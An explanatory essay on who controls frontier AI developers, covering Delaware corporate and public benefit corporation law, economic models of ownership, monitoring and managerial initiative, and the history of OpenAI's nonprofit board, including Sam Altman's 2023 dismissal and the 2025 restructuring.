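# Who controls frontier AI developers: nonprofit boards, state shareholders and employee votes

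## Ownership, control and the duties of a company board

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Most large companies answer to shareholders who vote in proportion to what they have invested, but several of these developers do not. A nonprofit oversees OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of the board at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on certain other matters. Governments and employees may also gain some control. A small number of people inside these companies decide which systems to train, how long to test them and when to release them. Company law and a few ideas from economics help explain who can overrule or replace those people, and whether that changes how they manage.

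### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders put money into a corporation, directors oversee it as a board, and executives run it from day to day. Most large listed American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules matter most. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the board and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document.

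Even a shareholder with 90% of the votes has no right, as a shareholder, to order the chief executive to halt a product. The shareholder has to act through the board. Holders of a majority of votes can normally remove directors with or without cause, and the new directors can then dismiss the chief executive. Many state statutes let a board fire an officer without giving a reason, according to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, though the officer keeps any rights under an employment contract.

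A charter can slow this process or give one class of shares more power over it. If the charter divides the board into three classes with staggered terms, only a third of the directors stand for election each year and shareholders can ordinarily remove a director only for cause, so a new majority of shareholders needs two annual meetings to take control of the board. The charter may also let one class of shares elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. If that class elects most of the board, its holder can keep a chief executive in office even if every other investor objects.

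Shareholders with small stakes often don't use their votes. An investor who owns 0.1% of a company and spends $1 million investigating its managers gets only 0.1% of any resulting gain. *Corporate Governance and Control* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2003) surveys the usual remedies, which include hostile takeovers, executive pay tied to results, and lawsuits. The most common remedy in most countries is a large shareholder with enough at stake to monitor the managers. But a large shareholder may also side with management against small shareholders, and rules that prevent this tend to give managers more discretion.

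### Profits without votes, votes without profits

A cash-flow right is a right to part of a company's profits or sale value. A control right is a right to make or block a given decision, such as electing directors. A share usually carries both, but a company's charter can separate them.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, each worth 1% of the profits. The founder owns ten shares with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other ninety with one vote each. The founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, and so elects the whole board while collecting a tenth of the profits. If the founder wants a project that will lose the company $50 million but bring the founder prestige they value at $8 million, the project goes ahead, because the founder's share of the loss is only $5 million. The investors bear the other $45 million. This gap between the founder's share of the votes and share of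 the profits can also make caution easier, since a founder who holds back a profitable but dangerous product gives up only a tenth of the forgone profit.

Lawyers call shares with extra votes supervoting shares. If a founder held ten of a company's 100 shares, and each of those ten carried 100 votes while the rest carried one, the founder could sell nine as ordinary one-vote shares and still outvote everyone else by 100 to 99. In a similar dispute, investors in Meta have sued to block a stock restructuring that they allege would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares without giving up control, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

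Suppose the company in the example issues one more share, with no claim on profits but the sole right to elect three of five directors. Its holder controls the board with no money at stake, and the founder, with 53%, elects only the other two. Anthropic's trust holds a share of roughly this kind, which carries no economic rights and can't be sold by the trust, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. A mission guardian is a body that holds control rights with little or no financial interest, and whose job is to keep a company to a stated purpose.

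### Decisions that no contract settles

Who controls a company matters largely because real contracts are vague and can't cover every future decision. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a revised Nobel lecture, sets out the theory that Oliver Hart built with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and John Moore in 1990. In this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control right over it, which is the right to decide whatever contracts leave out.

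In Hart's example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for "pure" coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but nobody thought to mention it in the contract. The mine's owner can deliver high-ash coal without breaking the contract, and can charge a high price to switch to low-ash coal because the plant has no other cheap supplier. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, the owner could order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refused.

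A promise to test AI models "adequately", like a promise to deliver pure coal, leaves the standard undefined. An investor or a government customer can write the promise into an agreement, but cannot list the abilities that a model two years away will have, the tests that would reveal them, or the result that would make release reckless. If a rival announces a launch when the engineers have run only half of their planned tests, no clause determines whether the company should release its model. The board has the legal right to decide, and whoever can replace the board can influence that decision.

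Contracts can transfer control when a measurable event occurs. Hart cites work by Kaplan and Strömberg on venture capital deals, where investors may gain voting or board control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A similar trigger for safety would be much harder to draft, because no measure of an unreleased model's danger is as settled as the accounting measures of earnings.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory. They argued that people who cannot describe future events may still foresee what those events would be worth to them, and could in principle base a contract on those payoffs. According to VoxEU, their argument turned Hart's later research away from residual control rights. The objection is probably weaker for AI developers than for coal mines, because it requires parties who can put values and probabilities on the outcomes.

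### Formal and real authority

A board can have the right to make a decision but little influence over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a superior, such as a board, can always overrule a subordinate, such as a chief executive. Each tries to learn which of several projects is good. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it prefers. If it learns nothing but its interests overlap somewhat with the executive's, it approves whatever an informed executive proposes, because the proposal is likely to be better than a blind choice.

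An invented example shows how far formal and real authority can diverge. A board learns enough to judge for itself in 20% of cases, and it decides those. In the other 80% it depends on the executive, who knows enough to make a proposal nine times out of ten, so the executive in effect decides 72% of all cases. In the last 8% neither knows enough and nothing happens. The board keeps its formal authority in every case. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency push real authority further down the hierarchy, and a release decision in a race with competitors is urgent almost by definition. Delaware law also tolerates this dependence, since it protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them.

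Real authority can come from being hard to replace as well as from having information. Hart observes that buying the coal mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager, who could then demand a huge raise for following orders. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in November 2023, when it used its formal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff, Altman was back in the job, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts.

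### Whom directors serve, and who can sue

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to use power for someone else's benefit. For directors it has two main parts: care, which includes informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty, which means keeping their private interests out of the decision. People have long disagreed about whose benefit directors should serve. Becht and colleagues trace the disagreement to the lawyer Adolf Berle, who argued in 1931 that directors hold their powers only for shareholders, and to Dodd, who replied that society could also ask a business to protect its workers and customers. Berle answered that managers responsible to several groups would become even less accountable to shareholders, but he accepted Dodd's view about twenty years later.

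In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue them for a breach, but customers and the general public cannot. Courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, so a board can pay for safety research or delay a product if it sees long-run value in doing so. Directors have less discretion when they sell control of the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, they must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, and judges look more closely at how they ran the sale, as *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) explains.

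A **nonprofit corporation** has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated mission. Its charter may let members elect the directors or let the board choose its own successors. Since no investor can sue, state attorneys general are largely responsible for enforcing the directors' duties. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, likens OpenAI's original position to a contract with California and Delaware, in which it accepted a binding mission in return for benefits such as tax exemption. Frazier also doubts that attorneys general still have the resources and political will to police large companies. A nonprofit may control a business, as OpenAI's does, but Delaware forbids a nonprofit to merge with a public benefit corporation.

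A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The law does not rank these, but a company's charter can, and OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Under the statute's safe harbor, directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

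The PBC duty is hard to enforce. The statute gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against directors. Only shareholders, who bear the financial cost of the mission, can sue over how directors balance competing interests. To do so, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, the threshold is $20 billion if it is private and $2 million if it is listed. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or submit to an audit unless its own rules require it.

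A **purpose trust** exists to carry out a purpose instead of to benefit particular people. As in any trust, the trustees must use the property they hold as the trust's terms direct. Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, explains that the common law normally required a beneficiary because somebody had to be able to enforce those terms. Charitable trusts were exempt because the attorney general could enforce them, but courts often struck down trusts for other purposes. Modern statutes address this by providing for an "enforcer." The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, approved in August 2025, lets the trust's terms name the enforcer and give that person the exclusive right to sue, so a trust's founders can choose the only person able to enforce it. If nobody is willing and able to serve, a court appoints an enforcer. Gary describes how Organically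 Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, adopted a purpose trust so that its founders could retire without exposing its mission to a takeover. Trustees must serve the trust's purpose, but the directors of a company whose shares the trust holds still owe the duties set by that company's legal form.

### A high bid from a buyer the board distrusts

Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $100 and a buyer offers $160. The directors believe this buyer would remove the safety checks and sell the models for mass surveillance. A second bidder, whom they trust, offers $130.

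The law professor Stavros Gadinis described a similar constraint to the Associated Press, using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He said Twitter's directors would have had to accept an offer so far above the company's value even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. This slightly overstates the duty, since Delaware law gives a board more freedom to keep a company independent than to choose the lower of two bids. But an ordinary board that had decided to sell for cash could not accept $130 instead of $160 on the grounds that it preferred the lower bidder's morals.

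For a PBC, the answer was unclear until July 29, 2026. Courts had decided almost no cases under the statute on sales of control, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). That day, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered $20 million in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. The shares had been worth $15.50 in 2021, and full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms*. Minority shareholders sued, alleging among other things that the committee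 had turned down a rival offer without properly examining it, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs*.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claim. He held that the Revlon mandate does not bind a PBC's directors, because a duty to get the best price conflicts with their duty to balance three interests, and that the safe harbor protected the directors in this case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) notes that Cook left open whether courts might still apply stricter review to how a PBC's board balances those interests.

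On this reasoning the AI developer's board could accept $130, or refuse both bids. It would need a valuation and evidence about the first buyer's plans, and Wachtell Lipton (2026) advises boards to keep a clear record of the interests they weighed. It would also need directors without a conflict of interest. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict, but a chief executive who expects the first buyer to fire the current management has a personal reason to find that buyer dangerous. MPower is also not a close precedent, because its directors accepted a low price to keep a struggling company alive. No court has yet ruled on a board that rejected a high offer for the sake of its mission.

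Under the ruling, the same safe harbor would protect a board that weighed the three interests and sold to the first buyer for $160, and the people under surveillance could not sue. PBC status also does not stop shareholders who want the $160, and hold enough votes, from replacing directors who refuse it with directors who will accept. To prevent that, a company has to give the votes that elect its board to someone other than those shareholders.

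## Managerial initiative and the cost of close control

Whoever elects a company's board can affect how hard its managers look for new products, research programs or deals, as well as how the company chooses between bids. Managers may put less work into this search if they expect a board or a large shareholder to overrule them. Economists call this unprompted work managerial initiative. No contract can specify it, because nobody can describe an idea that no one has had yet. Investors lose money when managers stop looking for good projects, but a mission guardian may see the loss differently, since it may exist partly to prevent some of those projects.

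### How monitoring discourages search

In early models, a company's value rose steadily with the size of its largest shareholder's stake. *Blockholders and Corporate Governance* (Edmans 2014) describes one such model, published by Shleifer and Vishny in 1986, in which a larger stake raises value because it gives the shareholder more reason to monitor management.

Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, showed that this monitoring also has a drawback. Graziano and Luporini (2005), in *Ownership Concentration, Monitoring and Optimal Board Structure*, build on their set-up, in which a company has a manager, one large shareholder and many small ones. Nearly all the projects the company could pursue would lose money, and the good ones look like the rest until somebody investigates. The manager can investigate, but doing so takes the manager's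 own time and effort. If the search succeeds, the manager favors a project that brings private benefits, such as the prestige of running a larger company or the chance to hire a friend.

The large shareholder can monitor the manager by making an effort to learn enough to judge the manager's choice and overrule it. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a shareholder who learns enough imposes the project worth more to shareholders, and one who does not lets the manager's favorite go ahead. So once the manager has found a project, overruling makes the company more valuable. But the manager has to decide how hard to search before knowing who will choose. The more likely the shareholder is to step in, the less the manager gains from finding a project, and the less the manager searches.

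The manager and the shareholder have a problem similar to that of the power plant and the coal mine in Hart's example. One side makes an investment that no contract covers, and the other can later take part of the return. Here the manager invests effort, and the shareholder can decide what becomes of it. Burkart and colleagues therefore describe tight control as a threat of expropriation, even when each decision to overrule the manager is efficient at the time.

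### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the owner overrules the manager with probability E, and the manager finds a project with probability 0.8(1 − E). A manager who never faces overruling finds a project 80% of the time, and a manager who always faces it doesn't bother to search. A project is worth 100 to the owner if the owner steps in and imposes a better version, and 30 if the manager's version goes ahead. Monitoring costs nothing. The expected value to the owner is

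0.8(1 − E)(30 + 70E).

As E rises, the chance that the manager finds a project, 0.8(1 − E), falls, while the average worth of a project, 30 + 70E, rises. With no overruling, the owner expects 0.8 × 30 = 24. The owner's expected value peaks at about 28.6 when E is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the manager then finds a project 57% of the time. At E = 1 every project would be worth 100, but the manager never finds one, so the owner gets nothing.

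In the example, the owner does at least as well with any rate of overruling up to 57% as with none, so the example does not favor leaving managers alone. The result also depends heavily on how managers respond to being overruled. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager searches until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is the private benefit from the manager's favorite project. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the manager's search falls in a straight line as overruling increases, as in the example. But if the certainty of being overruled reduced the manager's search by only 40%, instead of ending it, the owner would do best to overrule every time.

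### Why a small stake works as a promise

The owner in the example would like to promise to overrule only 29% of the time. The manager has little reason to believe such a promise, because once the manager has found a project, the owner gains 70 by breaking it.

Now suppose the owner must spend 10 to find out which version of a project is better. A sole owner gains 70 from checking, or 60 after the cost, and so checks every project. The manager foresees this and never searches, so the company is worth nothing. A shareholder with 10% of the shares would collect only 7 of the 70, and so would not spend the 10. If no shareholder owns more than that, the manager is safe from interference and searches fully, and the expected value of the company is 24. Checking becomes worthwhile for a shareholder only when their stake exceeds one-seventh, or about 14%.

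*Agency conflicts, ownership concentration, and legal shareholder protection* (Burkart and Panunzi, 2006) calls dispersed ownership a commitment device in this sense. The shareholders keep their formal rights, but none of them has enough at stake to use them often. In the 1997 model, the large shareholder chooses how closely to monitor, so interference rises gradually with the stake, and the best stake for the company may be well short of full ownership. The commitment can fail when the possible gain is large. The 10% shareholder who ignores a gain of 70 would collect 50 from a gain of 500, and would then pay to check. Burkart and colleagues show that shares can shift control as circumstances change, a feature economists usually associate with debt.

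Aghion and Tirole find that dividing the shares among more owners usually weakens monitoring, because each owner hopes that another will do the work. But it can also make the manager easier to overrule. Suppose each of five owners has an independent 20% chance of learning enough to overrule the manager without any effort, and no amount of effort can raise that chance. The chance that at least one of them can overrule the manager is then 67%. Owners with different aims may also veto more often, or the manager may play them off against each other.

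A mission guardian without cash-flow rights does not fit this account. It has no financial reason to monitor, so in a model based on financial incentives it would never interfere. If it does interfere, it is because its members care about the mission, their legal duties or their own reputations. Managers cannot tell from shareholdings how strong those motives are, so a guardian's zero stake reassures them less than a small investor's stake would. It also does not assure the public that the guardian will watch closely.

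Founders may have motives other than protecting initiative for keeping investors at a distance. Edmans describes a 1998 model by Pagano and Röell in which a founder takes a company public and limits the size of the largest outside stake. In that model, closer monitoring always raises company value. The founder limits it anyway, because monitoring reduces the founder's private benefits and an outside shareholder ignores that loss. Either motive would lead to much the same share structure, so the structure alone can't show whether a founder's stated reason is sincere.

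### Handing over the decision

In the model of Burkart and colleagues, shareholders keep the right to decide and rely on their small stakes to limit how often they use it. Aghion and Tirole also consider an owner who gives this right to the manager, whose choice then stands even when the owner knows of another project and prefers it.

Suppose the owner knows enough to choose a project half the time, and the owner's favorite would give the manager 40% of the benefit of the manager's own favorite. If the owner keeps the right to decide, a successful search helps the manager only when the owner knows too little to choose, so it is worth 50% of the full benefit on average. If the manager has the right to decide, a successful search always secures the full benefit. A manager who finds nothing can still adopt the owner's suggestion when there is one, which is worth 20% on average, so a successful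 search adds 80%. Delegation also gives the owner less reason to investigate, so the owner knows less.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that owners should delegate a decision when it matters little to them and a great deal to the manager, or when they can trust the manager's preferences. The release of a frontier AI model matters greatly to everyone involved, so this advice doesn't settle who should decide it. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the manager can start a project without approval and the owner can stop it later at a high cost, so the owner steps in only if the project turns out to be very bad. This arrangement suits products that a company can withdraw, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

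A company can also divide the work between two boards, as many European companies do. In Graziano and Luporini's model, a management board chooses projects, while the large shareholder controls a supervisory board that can dismiss the manager but cannot change the project. The manager searches harder than under a single board that the shareholder controls, and expected profits are higher. The gain can be large enough that the shareholder prefers two boards, despite giving up the choice of project.

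That result depends heavily on the assumption that the manager's favorite project and the shareholder's favorite earn the same profit and differ only in who gets the private benefits. Overruling the manager therefore doesn't raise profits, although it does in the 1997 model. The shareholder in this model also dismisses managers only for low ability. If a supervisory board fired managers for choosing projects it disliked, the managers would have much the same reason to stop searching as before.

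### How monitoring can weaken performance pay

An owner might try to replace monitoring with a bonus. A manager who values a favorite project at $8 million but would receive $10 million for the owner's favorite will recommend the owner's favorite without pressure. Aghion and Tirole find that higher performance pay gives managers more real authority, because it makes them search harder and leaves the owner with less net profit to protect, and so less reason to monitor.

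Close monitoring in turn weakens the bonus as an incentive to search. In Aghion and Tirole's model with performance pay, the owner can discover a good project alone and must still pay the bonus when it succeeds. If this happens half the time, the manager collects the $10 million in those cases without having to search, so the bonus rewards search only in the other half. Burkart and colleagues also conclude that monitoring, and therefore concentrated ownership, may conflict with performance pay.

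Burkart and Panunzi treat pay as a way to restore the initiative that monitoring discourages. Suppose a search costs the manager 5 and offers expected private benefits of 8. If monitoring cuts those benefits to 3, the manager stops searching unless shareholders add at least 2 in expected pay that depends on finding a project. Shareholders can instead reduce the largest stake, which makes monitoring less intense. Like monitoring, legal protection for shareholders reduces initiative because it limits what managers can take for themselves. Strong laws combined with close monitoring may therefore leave the manager too little incentive to search.

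Incentive pay works best where an owner can measure results. The historian Alfred Chandler, cited by Aghion and Tirole, observed that General Electric's headquarters ran mature businesses through budgets and bonuses in the 1980s. But it was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where new products and uncertain results made bonuses hard to design. AI developers resemble the latter, because a training run may take years to produce returns and a bonus for quick revenue could reward a release that the company later regrets.

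### A controller who wants fewer projects

Lost initiative is a cost in these models because a project's value is measured by what it brings shareholders and managers. If every project in the worked example also did harm of 20 to outsiders, whichever version went ahead, an owner who ignored the harm would still prefer to overrule 29% of the time. A controller who counted it would maximize 0.8(1 − E)(10 + 70E) and prefer to overrule about 43% of the time.

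| Chance of overruling | Chance of finding a project | Value to the owner | Value after harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.29 | 57% | 28.6 | 17.1 |
| 0.43 | 46% | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the rate moves from 29% to 43%, the owner loses about 1.1, while harm to outsiders falls by about 2.3. A researcher who looked only at the company's value would conclude that the controller monitored too much. If each project caused 100 in harm, the controller would do best to overrule every time, and the manager would stop searching.

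Discouraging all projects is a crude way to prevent harm, however. Suppose instead that one project in ten does harm of 200 and the others do none, so the average harm is still 20. A guardian who can recognize the dangerous projects blocks them and overrules the manager on 29% of the rest. Even if the manager gets nothing from a blocked project, he or she now finds a project 51% of the time instead of 46%. The total value is 23.1 instead of 18.3, and outsiders suffer no harm. This improvement depends on the guardian's knowledge, since a guardian who could not tell the projects apart would have to go back to discouraging them all.

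Aghion and Tirole distinguish managers' search for projects from cases in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, closer checking improves behavior without discouraging useful initiative. A rule that no model goes on sale until it has completed a listed set of tests works in much the same way. Close control discourages initiative when it is meant to catch dangers that nobody thought to list, because the guardian then has to judge each proposal as it comes.

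Initiative also includes work that a safety-minded guardian would want. A research manager may propose a new test for deceptive behavior or a better way to stop misuse. If the guardian habitually replaces such plans with its own, the manager has less reason to develop another. Tightening or loosening control in general affects both kinds of initiative.

### Does close control harm innovation?

The argument that close control does more harm than good depends on four claims. Managers must find valuable projects that owners could not easily find themselves, and they must search much less when they expect interference. Owners must be unable to credibly promise not to interfere. Finally, the lost projects must be worth more than the owners' corrections.

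Aghion and Tirole expect owners to keep control of activities they know well from experience, because managers' initiative matters little there. They expect more delegation when a change is new to the industry than when it copies what others have done, though they call the evidence for this weak. A part-time board at a frontier developer is unlikely to know more than the research staff about an untried training method, but it may know more about law, politics or the history of industrial accidents, which also matter to a release.

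Much of what a board knows comes from the managers it oversees, and they can choose what to tell it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager might still get 30% of the benefit if the board chose the project, and have a 60% chance of finding a favorite project. Because 30% is less than 60%, the manager would rather keep the board uninformed. In Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a manager who shares information gets better advice, but the board may use the information to revise its opinion of the manager's ability. A board may therefore do better to commit to monitoring less.

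The claim that managers search less under control has an exception, because unwatched managers may coast. Suppose a manager already knows of a comfortable project that loses the company money but gives the manager 70% of the personal benefit of the best project a search could find. A manager with full freedom gains only the remaining 30% by searching. If the owner blocks the comfortable project and has a 20% chance of overruling any other, searching is worth 80%, so control makes the manager work harder. Aghion and Tirole raise this case in a footnote and answer that the owner can delegate everything except the comfortable project, by forbidding it in advance or keeping a veto over it. This works if the owner can recognize coasting, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a research program is slow because its managers are coasting or because the work takes time.

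Managers may also search because they care about the work. Someone who wants to cure a disease or build a safe AI system may keep searching even if others choose the final project, in which case discretion matters less. But control could weaken that motivation too. Graziano and Luporini cite an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which one participant could either leave a choice to another or restrict the options. Restricted participants were less willing to act in the first participant's interest and performed worse than those who were trusted. This supports the claim that people resent control, but it is weaker evidence of how a chief executive with a large stake and a public reputation would respond to a board.

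Owners can also make restraint believable without giving up shares. One way is to deal with many managers over time and build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Another is to take on too many businesses to watch any of them closely. Aghion and Tirole show that some overload leaves the owner better off, because managers can see that the owner has no time to interfere. A promise to stay away would not work, since the owner could break it whenever a project looked interesting. A trust or nonprofit that oversees a single company can use neither method, so its restraint may have to come from written limits on its powers.

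### Evidence from privately owned companies

It is hard to find out whether large shareholders change what managers do. An investor may buy a large stake because a company is about to improve, or some third factor may both attract the investor and improve the company. Comparing stakes in one year with results in the next doesn't solve this problem, because investors buy in anticipation. A convincing study needs something that changes the size of a stake without otherwise affecting the company. In 2014, Edmans knew of one study that had used such a change for individual investors, but of none for large shareholders in general. He considered even the basic question of whether large shareholders affect company value unanswered.

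Edmans cites a 2009 study by Holderness in which 96% of American companies had a shareholder with at least 5%, the level at which American law requires disclosure. The median stake among these large shareholders was only 8.9%. Researchers who compare companies just above and below 5% are therefore mostly comparing companies with weak monitors to companies with slightly weaker ones, and they learn little about the effect of an owner who can replace the whole board.

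Some findings have the shape one would expect from the 1997 model. Haddaji (2009) found an inverted-U relationship between changes in the largest shareholder's stake and company value, which rose at first and then fell. Share returns were also lower than expected when relatively large holdings increased, and higher than expected when smaller holdings did. But Haddaji attributes the decline in value to large shareholders enriching themselves at the expense of small ones, not to managers who stop searching. Both explanations produce the same curve, so one cannot distinguish between them from these results.

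Companies' own accounts are suggestive but weaker evidence. Aghion and Tirole point to Chandler's history of Du Pont and General Motors, which gave their divisions more power as the companies grew, officially to encourage initiative at lower levels. This shows what executives said, and perhaps believed, but not whether division heads then produced more or better projects. Ponomareva et al. (2019) argue that boards which control strategic decisions restrain self-serving managers but also limit the pursuit of new opportunities. They expect this trade-off to be sharper in companies whose managers have more discretion, and suggest that boards there may weigh it when choosing between control over strategy and control through financial results.

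A more direct test would track what managers propose before anyone overrules them. Aghion and Tirole suggest questionnaires, studies of whom a decision benefits, and counts of how often superiors reverse their subordinates. They warn that the counts need correcting for self-censorship, since managers drop projects they expect a superior to reject. A board that has never vetoed anything may therefore be weak, or it may be strong enough that managers don't bring it proposals it would reject.

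## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit has a clearer record of intervention than most overseers, which makes it possible to compare its legal powers with its actual influence. Its board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, and its safety committee has formally asked for delays to two model releases.

Until October 2025, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the management of the whole business and could in principle decide anything about it. Since then the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of a separate company, OpenAI Group. It can veto a short list of changes to that company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The company's board and executives decide almost everything else, from prices to the choice of chief executive.

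### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models required. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above their caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an essay by a scholar of nonprofits.

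This arrangement separated profits from votes almost completely. Microsoft reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The nonprofit had full control but only about 2% of the equity, plus a claim on profits above the caps, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the company's critics. The statement adds that the nonprofit had reserved the right to govern AGI, which was excluded from Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology. In Hart's terms, the nonprofit held the residual control right over AGI, which might be the most valuable thing the company ever makes.

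The nonprofit had little money of its own to exercise that right. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, cautioned in the article that tax filings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI's products served its mission. But on that budget the nonprofit couldn't employ many people to check on a fast-growing AI company, so its directors had to rely on what the company's staff told them.

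### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside members removed Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did.

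No investor, including Microsoft, could vote to reverse the decision. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and negotiated with Altman over the weekend about a return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

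On Monday, employees threatened in a letter to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many of them also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors lobbied for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board.

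Late on November 21 the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, but not as a director. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever also left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The four directors always had the legal right to fire Altman, but they lacked a successor whom the staff would follow, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was ready to rebuild much of the company in-house. The directors eventually used their formal authority to appoint their own replacements.

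Testimony later showed how much the board depended on Altman's subordinates for information. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission for profit. In an October 2025 deposition for that case, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, and that much of its evidence came from Murati. So the board acted on a case assembled by two executives, who both signed the letter within days demanding that the board resign. Sutskever also testified that the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic.

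The dismissal is limited evidence of how a dispute over safety would play out. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board never published its reasons, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. If a board fired a chief executive over a documented danger and released the documents, it might split the staff instead of uniting them, though it would still face a partner able to hire everyone who left.

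### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

Investors gained more influence over OpenAI's structure the following year. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Mint. That December OpenAI proposed to let the business run itself as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have hired its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than a minority shareholder.

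OpenAI could not easily do this without the support of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, pressed the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it credited to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that month that the nonprofit would also become a significant shareholder, with money and technology for charitable programs.

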